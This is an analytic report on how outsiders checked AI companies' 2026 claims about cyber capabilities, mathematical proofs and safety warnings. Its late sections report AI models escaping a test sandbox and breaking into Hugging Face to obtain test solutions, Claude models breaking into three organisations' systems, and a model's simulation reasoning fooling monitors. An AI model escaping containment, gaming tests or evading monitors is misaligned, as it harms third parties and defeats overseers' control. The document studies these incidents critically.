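The other reason is that the tests were nearly saturated, meaning the best models already scored close to the maximum. Two models near that limit look equal even if one could solve far harder problems. Anthropic had the same difficulty at launch and relied on searches for new flaws instead. These produced impressive examples but no score that outsiders could compare.

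Two harder benchmarks from university researchers then showed a large gap between Mythos and other models, which meant the sceptics' early comparisons had understated what Mythos could do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that on ExploitBench, Mythos gained full control of the target program for 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did this for any flaw with the same supporting software, though one did it for two flaws with a company's private tools. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos exploited 157 as intended and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results and the records of each attempt.

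### Finding flaws

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret, because there was no good benchmark for it. Epoch AI instead counted serious flaws in the public register for 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

However, the effort put into finding flaws rose at the same time. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. If a company finds 100 flaws for $1 million one year and 360 for $6 million the next, it has found more flaws but fewer per dollar. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching.

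Earlier models were already good at finding security flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla's later figures suggest that both the model and the effort put into searching mattered. According to Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with new search software, and then to 423 in April with Mythos.

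The partners praised the model. Mozilla compared it to an elite security researcher, though it found no new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said it had done the equivalent of a year of testing in three weeks with several leading models, including OpenAI's. But the partners had received free access, so they weren't neutral. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors had been too. Mythos probably improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

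### Five findings at curl

The best-known counterexample is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos, waited for weeks without getting it, and then had someone else run the scan for him. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the scan report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After some hours of checking, his team kept one and rated it as low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including about a dozen security flaws. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than those tools and judged the hype to be "primarily marketing".

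He limited his conclusion to one program. He also praised the report's descriptions of about 20 other bugs and wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding security problems, so he accepted that Mythos was capable but disputed that it was a leap.

curl is an unusually hard test because so many people and tools had searched it before. Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools had already found everything that Mythos could have found there. But curl still had many flaws left. In late May the project expected to have published about 30 for the year by the end of June. By November it had confirmed 81, according to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. New code may have introduced some of them, but the scan in May probably missed many that were already present. This is evidence against a great leap in finding flaws, though not strong evidence, because it was a single scan and Stenberg doesn't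 say how much elicitation went into it.

In November, curl received 45 more reports from a free scanning service that Anthropic had launched for open-source projects. Stenberg's team confirmed that 41 of them (91%) identified real bugs, but only five (11%) identified security flaws, all of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg didn't know which Claude model had written the reports.

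### Seven months of fixes

Anthropic's own records now allow a broader check. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
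| Reported flaws for which the developers published a fix | 629 |
| Flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the last figure with the first to get a success rate of 0.6%, which it calls "a staggering failure". It adds that between early September and November, Anthropic listed almost 12,000 more findings but recorded only 15 more fixes.

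The numbers are correct, but the comparison exaggerates the failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck used the narrower count of fixes. Developers had published fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 12%. In May, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith passed on to other security specialists in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but outsiders can't check that number.

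The reporting also contained errors. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic has reported almost 13% of the 5,276 valid flaws in the ledger and that developers haven't yet fixed them. His figure of 4,866 is actually 92% of the valid flaws. It is 13% of all 37,966 findings, most of which no human has checked.

A low rate of fixes reflects the limits of the people who have to check and repair the flaws more than the limits of the model. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked" by human checking, and it has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to developers who agreed to receive them. That moves the checking to people like Stenberg, who wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on security reports from many sources.

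VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on quality. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the reviewed findings are real, but that figure covers only a sixth of all findings and includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that the developers won't bother to fix. The severity ratings look worse. KIberblick repeats an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the software's developers gave only 51.3% those ratings. In April, the experts Anthropic hired had almost always agreed with the model's ratings. Developers know better how people use their software, but they may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical.

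Both critics have commercial interests in this area. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and KIberblick runs a small AI flaw-finding service, which it compares favourably with Anthropic's.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 registered flaws it credits to Anthropic. Its researcher Patrick Garrity told Open Source Security (2026), a podcast, that the number of flaws attackers exploit each year was not growing, although the number on record had risen sharply. These findings count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, because the restriction may have prevented some attacks and victims may not have noticed others.

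### The claim, part by part

| Part of the claim | Judgment on the evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A leap in exploiting flaws | Well supported, including by outside tests |
| A leap in finding flaws | Great ability, but an uncertain improvement on earlier models |
| Thousands of serious flaws | Thousands of real flaws, with severity probably overstated |
| Better than all but the most skilled humans | Plausible for some tasks, with no direct comparison |
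| Danger from a general release | Plausible for weakly defended targets, unknown for others |

The clearest overclaiming came from people who repeated Anthropic's claim. Anthropic had said that Mythos found and exploited flaws in every major operating system, which is easy to hear as a claim that it could break into every computer. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told viewers in April that Mythos could "break into almost any computer on Earth", but later withdrew the statement. Anthropic had not shown that the model could combine enough flaws to break into a fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux machine, and iPhones are even harder to break into.

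Wiblin also made the best argument for staying alarmed, which is that society's response should depend on what AI can do in total, not on how far one model is ahead. If GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos, dangerous abilities were spreading faster than Anthropic had suggested. He is right that software needs to be repaired quickly, but his argument weakens the case for withholding Mythos, because restricting one model achieves little if attackers can use another just as good. That case therefore depended on the claim that Mythos was a leap forward, especially in exploitation, where the evidence turned out to be strongest.

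### Was the restriction reasonable?

Anthropic had to decide before most of this evidence existed. It knew that Mythos had exploited the Firefox flaws 181 times, compared with twice for its predecessor, that developers had fixed almost none of the new flaws, and that some of its engineers with no security training had asked Mythos for a working exploit in the evening and had one by morning. It didn't yet have safeguards it trusted, and planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous model. Wiblin later conceded that a general release with very strict filters would probably have been fine, but in April Anthropic had not shown that such filters worked.

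A delay was also easy to reverse. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The company had therefore added the protection it had said was missing, so the launch doesn't show that the April warning was false.

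In its announcement, Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, though it calls the figure hard to estimate. That is about $86 billion over the nine weeks of the delay. If an unprotected release had raised that cost by just 1%, the extra damage would have been about $860 million. Nobody knows whether the effect would have been ten times that or almost nothing, or how much the delay hurt legitimate users. Even so, a careful decision-maker wouldn't have needed to be sure of the danger to decide to wait.

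The restriction had weaknesses that were visible at the time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis that took the threat seriously, noted that most evaluations relied on the developer's own reports and that the programme seemed to leave out the major makers of equipment that controls power grids and water plants. It also found that it was unclear how much of the help would reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The delay in giving curl access suggests this worry was justified. The head start was also less useful than Anthropic had hoped, at least for open-source software. Developers had fixed only 97 of the reported flaws by late May, less than three weeks before the general release.

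Restricting the model was reasonable on the evidence available in April, but asking the public to take the reasons on trust was harder to defend. Anthropic couldn't safely publish unfixed flaws, but it could have let independent testers run the version that its partners received and publish their results on the day of the announcement. That would have avoided weeks of argument over scores from the wrong version.

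## What happened when mathematicians checked AI companies' claims?

The argument over Claude Mythos lasted for months partly because outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence. Mathematics is a better place to try out ways of checking claims, because anyone with enough training can search a proof for mistakes. Between October 2025 and December 2026, mathematicians checked AI companies' claims by looking up old papers, debating proofs online, grading them blind, and running them through proof-checking software.

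### Ten problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site had listed them as "open", which means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called the post embarrassing. By 20 October it had disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it had apologised.

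The claim was easy to correct because it concerned problems on a public list, and the solutions were in papers that anyone could read. Nobody needed access to GPT-5 or had to judge a new proof. Bloom also avoided understating the model's ability, writing that its literature search was "already useful and impressive enough". GPT-5 had found solutions that Bloom, who maintains the list, had missed.

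### Ten sealed answers

A literature search can show that a proof is old but not that a new one is right. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which eleven mathematicians tested whether AI could prove something new. They chose ten questions from their own research that they had answered, in at most five pages each, but not published. On 5 February 2026 they posted the questions and kept the answers encrypted for about a week, while anyone could try to solve them with any AI system.

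The problems were well protected, but the way people used the systems was not. Entrants ran their own tests, nobody verified how much human help the AI had received, and the expert review consisted of an informal online discussion. The results differed greatly between public models and company systems:

| System | Correct proofs out of ten |
|---|---|
| Public models, tested by the organisers | 2 |
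| Public models, with outsiders' efforts to combine them | 3 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 5, after a first estimate of 6 |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |

These counts come from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Even the public models' score of two is slightly generous, because a nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed. The two companies' systems together solved perhaps eight problems. If so, both solved only three of them (5 + 6 − 8), and either company's score alone understated what AI could do that week.

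OpenAI posted its proofs on 14 February, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found fault with the second one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, removed that proof from the count, leaving five. The correction took six days, while some of the arguments about Mythos took months.

In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed that staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training and solved more problems as the week went on. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Google said that nobody had helped Aletheia, but outsiders couldn't confirm that. The experiment therefore showed fairly well which proofs were right, but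 not how much of the gap between company systems and public models came from better AI.

It also showed how much work wrong proofs create. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would overstate a known result or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

### Thirty referees

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they accepted only systems built on public models, gave each one 24 hours for ten new problems, and allowed no human help. They then replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only repairs so easy that the referee wouldn't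 need to see them.

Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that make chatbots check and improve one another's answers. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without one.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Total passed | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA's harness | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
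| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Princeton's Momus | 0 | 1 | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil might have scored seven by itself, but errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from producing anything for the sixth problem, which the other two systems based on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved. Technical faults also corrupted parts of Princeton's run.

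The referees caught mistakes that most readers would have missed. For the fourth problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem isn't in that paper, and it was essentially what ChatGPT had to prove. For the fifth, ChatGPT cited a real result that holds almost everywhere but used it as though it held everywhere. The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find that error.

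Expert grades are still less exact than they look. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the June proofs to test software that looks for errors. After excluding one system whose proofs were full of mistakes, it kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, 16 of 29. Some of the disagreements were small. For example, one referee wanted minor revisions to ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem, while the other found it essentially flawless.

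First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and used the money to create problems and pay referees. It published the solutions, the referees' reports and the logs, so a reader who suspects favouritism can check the grades.

### Pessimistic readings

Reporters described the scores accurately but drew conclusions that soon went out of date. In February, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* opened by saying that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In June, Scientific American published *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and Nature published *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*.

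No humans took the June test. The people who set the problems had already solved them, in one case after four or five months of serious effort, while the AI systems had a day. The organisers had tried the problems on several public models beforehand, and those models had solved none of the ten. That was a sensible way to find hard problems, but it means that the score of six out of ten doesn't measure the share of research problems that AI could solve. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, notes that limiting the test to public models excluded Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos. That limit would suit a mathematician choosing a tool, but it would have led an official to underestimate what AI companies could do.

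In the third round, whose results came out on 14 October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The problems were new and the scoring had changed to a scale from −1 to 1, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who had worked on UCLA's harness, warns against pooling the rounds. The rise from six solved problems to nine encourages AI's supporters but doesn't measure the rate of progress.

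In May, an internal OpenAI model also disproved a famous conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. This time, OpenAI had asked outside mathematicians for comments. One of them, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, wrote that no earlier AI proof "has come close", as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people substantially improved on the result within weeks. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems.

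Sceptics then pointed out that AI's most celebrated mathematical results were counterexamples rather than proofs. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* drew on an essay in which Gowers made this observation. A counterexample is often easier to check than a general proof, and perhaps easier for a machine to search for. But Gowers had also written that the models could find proofs of difficult statements.

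Two such proofs followed within months. According to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

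On 4 December OpenAI added a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its internal model had constructed a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

### What Lean checks

The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of computer code and no paper. A referee who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. Lean made it possible to check the proof much faster, in these steps:

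1. A person or an AI writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. They write the proof in the same language, and Lean breaks it down into elementary steps.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already accepted.
4. If a single step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because 100 = 1 + 99 and any other even number can be split the same way. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but it wouldn't help answer the original question. Yates (2026) made this point in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day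 of Alpöge's announcement, writing that experts would still have to examine the formal statement.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof eight days earlier. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) explains how the Riemann proof met each of them:

| Question | How people checked |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which specialists had already examined |
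| Does all the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, using about 100 GB of memory, and got identical proof files |
| Has anyone slipped in a changed definition or an extra axiom? | Others restated the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched |
| Could the kernel itself have a bug? | Several independently written kernels checked the proof, one of them in 27 minutes and 42 seconds |

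The last question is reasonable, since Lean's official kernel once had such a bug, which its developers fixed within four hours of its discovery. On 21 November, a day after the announcement, the two organisations that look after Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. They had "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Both organisations gain prestige from such a success, but dozens of people repeated the check themselves and so didn't have to trust them.

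A Lean file may also cover only part of an announcement. OpenAI claims in six papers on the Poincaré conjecture that infinitely many of the unusual spheres exist, but Lean checked one, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). One is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also gave two arguments, only one of which has a Lean version. The other uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense!" and invited people to have their AIs write one.

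### Credit, help and cost

Lean would accept the same file whoever wrote it, so its check doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. The main evidence of Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is Alpöge's own account. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he started with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards one in which it might be possible to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. It would therefore overstate the model's part to say that Claude proved the hypothesis, and understate it to say that a mathematician did so with software. Alpöge has a reason to play up Claude's part, because he works for the company that sells it, but he also has an obvious reason to want credit for himself.

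In the June round, several solutions to the second problem followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without crediting him for it, in places line by line and with the same labels in the diagrams. The referees passed them because the mathematics was correct, but thought a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately for the missing credit.

Successful proofs also give no information about failed attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, but the reported remark doesn't include a number. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted failures on a different set of problems. In September it gave five models one attempt each at 68 Erdős conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other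 models none. Astra's failed attempts went over budget, at $545 to $572 each, because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices. Astra also resolved a third conjecture, but that attempt didn't count because it cost $405. Its 65 failures cost about $36,000 in total.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested AI systems on 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Evaluators judged that Astra solved an average of 14% of them and every other system less than 8%. AI can now solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but in these tests it failed on most of the open problems it tried.

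In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the race itself. Their declaration, published on Tao's blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems in many fields. The medallists complain that companies treat problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians solve them mainly to understand something. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas and cite the people who had the earlier ones. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

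Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that some mathematicians care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He didn't want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was wrong, and he feared a bitter split in the profession. He disclosed that OpenAI gives him free early access to models but has never paid him. His research group had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the success of language models removed much of the reason for that work.

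Two other replies went further. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they produced, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Neither side of the debate over the declaration disputed that the proofs were correct. They disagreed about what the proofs are worth, which a proof checker can't determine.

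### Why safety claims are harder to correct

Corrections came fastest when the claim was precise and the evidence was public. Bloom needed a list of problems and some old papers, and the people who checked the Riemann proof needed Alpöge's files and a large computer. None of them had to ask a company for access to its model. Buzzard's questions also helped, because he published them before the proof appeared, so nobody could accuse him of fitting them to the result. When outsiders needed to know how a system had produced its answers, as in February, they made no progress until First Proof ran the systems itself.

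Experts can also check some claims that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model writes a program that breaks into a browser, an expert can run it to see whether it works. But few people can safely be given the program, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be published without endangering anyone.

Unlike a mathematical claim, a safety claim such as "these safeguards are good enough" has no agreed formal statement, because it depends on who attacks, how hard they try and how much harm is acceptable. A company could make it precise, for example by claiming that no one with a week and $10,000 can get weapons instructions past its filters. Even then, the evidence would be a record of the attacks testers had thought of, rather than a proof that software could check. One successful attack would refute the claim, just as one counterexample refutes a conjecture, so outsiders could quickly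 correct overstated safety claims if they had access to the right version and permission to publish.

Mathematicians were also much slower to correct understatement than exaggeration. Bloom could refute Weil within days because the papers already existed, but refuting the June headlines required a proof that no AI had yet written. Stronger systems didn't produce new results until the autumn. If an understated ability is dangerous, the first demonstration of it might be an attack.

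## How does overclaiming bias a risk assessment?

Overstating a danger can bias a risk assessment in either direction, depending on whether the assessor believes the claim. An example with invented numbers shows both errors.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability. A careful company announces a danger in 90% of the cases where one exists and in 5% of the cases where none does. A second company announces real dangers just as often, but it also announces one in 60% of the cases where none exists, perhaps because the publicity helps sales. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the danger is real after an announcement:

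P = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability before the announcement, t is how often the company announces a real danger, and f is how often it announces one that doesn't exist. For the careful company, P is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. For the second company, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or 14%.

If safeguards cost 20 and prevent a loss of 100, they are worth buying when the probability of danger is above 20%. The careful company's announcement therefore justifies the safeguards. Officials can't tell the second company's true announcements from its false ones, so even a true one doesn't justify buying them.

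The table shows the total cost of safeguards and losses over 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Officials' policy | Careful company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every announcement | 3,700 | 13,600 |
| Ignore every announcement | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The second company makes 630 announcements, 90 true and 540 false. Officials who trust it as much as the careful company believe each announced danger is 67% likely to be real. They spend 12,600 on safeguards, including 10,800 on false alarms, and lose another 1,000 to the ten dangers it never announced. Officials who distrust it save the 12,600 but ignore 90 true warnings. Ignoring the second company costs less than trusting it, but if officials also ignore the careful company, they lose 6,300 more than if they had trusted it.

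Officials can also pay for a test. A perfectly accurate one would let them buy safeguards only for real dangers. It would be worth up to 11.4 after an announcement by the second company and up to 6.7 after one by the careful company.

Hype can also lead people to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an official reads the second company's announcement, a newspaper story based on it and a speech based on the story, and counts them as three independent warnings. For each one, the official multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:9 to about 3.4:9, a probability of 27%. The official then buys safeguards that the announcement alone didn't justify.

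The company's reliability matters less when the possible loss is very large. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, safeguards would be worth buying at any probability above 2%, so officials should buy them without waiting for an announcement.

Real assessors rarely have such numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* how assessors could update their estimates with benchmark results, simulated attacks and incidents, but warn that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated inputs. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most advanced models but doesn't define the term. Nobody knows the value of f for any AI company, so readers have to guess how much to discount its warnings.

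### Discounted warnings

Some readers now discount warnings about AI almost completely. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the writer Richard Seymour, who called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" because technology executives had used such claims for publicity for more than a decade. When AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, a writer for Common Dreams wrote that "a rogue agent doubles as a press release". Constellation Research raised the same suspicion with business readers in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, which included the question "Real worry or marketing?". These examples don't show how common this reaction is or whether it led anyone to take fewer precautions.

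Phillips answers with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf is real and the false alarms stop people from responding to it. The formula supports part of his argument. An announcement by the second company still raises the probability of danger, but only from 10% to 14%. It would be evidence of safety only if the company announced dangers more often when they didn't exist than when they did. A company's poor record is therefore a reason to give its warnings little weight and to look for evidence from people who gain less from such warnings. Phillips mentions Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system.

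In the most serious of the 2026 cases, some of the evidence came from a source other than OpenAI. Hugging Face, the AI platform that was attacked, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. A reader who gave OpenAI's statements no weight would still have known that an attack had taken place.

Research on how people respond to sirens or hospital alarms may not apply to AI warnings. People who hear a storm siren soon find out whether the storm came, so they can learn how often the siren is wrong, but people who read that a model could help make a weapon may never find out whether that was true. A precaution that works can also make a true warning look false. Phillips lists the Y2K bug among the predicted disasters that never happened, but programmers had spent years repairing software before 2000. The restriction on Claude Mythos may also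 have made a true warning look false.

In the same month, Futrelle (2026) had the opposite reaction in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, drawing the lesson "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively" from the recent reports. Whether he or Seymour was closer to the truth depends on the evidence about each incident.

### When a safeguard falls short

Besides leading a company to release a model it should withhold, overstated safety can lead it to drop other precautions.

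Suppose a company tests a dangerous model in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The company believes the sandbox stops 99.9% of escape attempts, but it stops only 90%. A live monitor would catch 90% of the remaining attempts, so with both, only 1% would succeed. The company thinks the monitor is unnecessary and doesn't install it, so 10% succeed. That is ten times the rate with the monitor and a hundred times the rate the company expects.

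OpenAI's sandbox fell short in this way in July 2026. To measure its models' full ability to attack software, the company ran them without the safeguards that normally block such attacks. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", but the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that staff did not stop the test after a security alert on 27 June, and conceded that early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

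OpenAI ran a risky test because it trusted the sandbox, and a company makes the same kind of judgment when it releases a dangerous model because it trusts its filters. Limiting access can also fail. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* repeats a Bloomberg report that outsiders accessed Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted launch.

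Adding safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts let through 1% only if they fail independently. If the second misses everything the first misses, 10% get through. Anthropic found a shared weakness when it tested new monitors on records of its own models' break-ins. One model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic reports that the monitors that read this reasoning would have missed the attack because they accepted the same conclusion. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

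### Negligence or bad behaviour?

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own, from January.

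Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, treated the break-ins as company negligence in a September column for MIT Technology Review. The column appeared in Turkish as Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026). Gebru and Bender argue that phrases such as "rogue models" shift responsibility from companies to their products, which lets the companies advertise those products as superhuman and avoid answering for their own actions.

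InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the column, adds that Gebru and Bender cite security experts who blamed the break-ins on OpenAI's failure to follow established practice. Gebru and Bender want officials to rely on independent specialists rather than press releases. They also played down AI's results in mathematics, two weeks before OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof weakens that part of their argument, but it has no bearing on who was responsible for the break-ins.

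There is good evidence of negligence. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, but the team could still have discovered it late. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers said the attack was conspicuous, used old techniques and should have been stopped.

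Some critics exaggerated. In Newstex's *From simulation to reality*, a security professional says OpenAI didn't appear to have taken "any basic measures" to isolate the model. But OpenAI had restricted the test's network access, and the models got around the restriction through a previously unknown flaw.

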